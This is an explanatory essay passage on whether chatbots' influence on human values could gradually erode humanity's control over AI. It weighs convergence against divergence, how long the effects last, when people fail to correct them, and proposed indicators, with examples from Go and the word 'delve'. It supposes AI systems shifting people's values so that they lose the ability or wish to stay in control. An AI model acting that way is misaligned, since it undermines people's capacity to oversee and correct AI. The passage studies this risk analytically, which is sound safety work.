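To threaten human control, the influence would have to push people in a common direction. Influences that push people in different ways largely cancel, like the random drift in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as the ability to set goals together and change them later, and attributes humanity's resilience to the tendency of its many parts to fail in different ways. If most people rely on a few similar models, they could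 all make the same mistake at once. The evidence for such a convergence is mixed, both in simulations of lock-in and in records of real conversations. The shared direction would also have to weaken people's ability or wish to stay in control, which a harmless convergence, such as everyone starting to say *delve*, would not do.

Divergence may also be unsafe. If rival assistants push political camps further apart, the camps may be unable to agree on any limit to AI, even one that would benefit them all.

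Some effects of chatbots on opinions and moral judgements have lasted for two weeks to a month, though the effects on political opinions shrank by more than half. Even an influence that fades can have a permanent effect if people use the system every day. The risk then depends on whether they could stop using it, and whether they would change back if they did. People who grow up using AI may have no earlier values to return to.

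So far, people have often corrected such influences. Podcasters dropped *delve* once it had become a sign of AI writing, and cameras stopped most cheating in important online Go tournaments. Companies can also retrain a model, which isn't possible with an ideology. Correction fails if nobody notices the change, if those who notice have come to prefer it, or if they would lose too much by acting alone. Go professionals already face the last of these problems. Lee Sedol saw what engines had done to the game he loved but could do nothing about it except retire.

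These conditions are linked. The longer a change lasts, the fewer people remember anything else, and the less likely anyone is to try to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of national income goes to human workers, how many major business decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. Those figures would show where AI is displacing people, but would be only indirect evidence of whether people's values have changed. Asking an AI to find out would run into Dai's problem again, because the people judging its answer might already have changed. They would need some record of what people cared about before they began using AI. In Go, records of moves go back centuries, but they don't include the players' reasons for making them.
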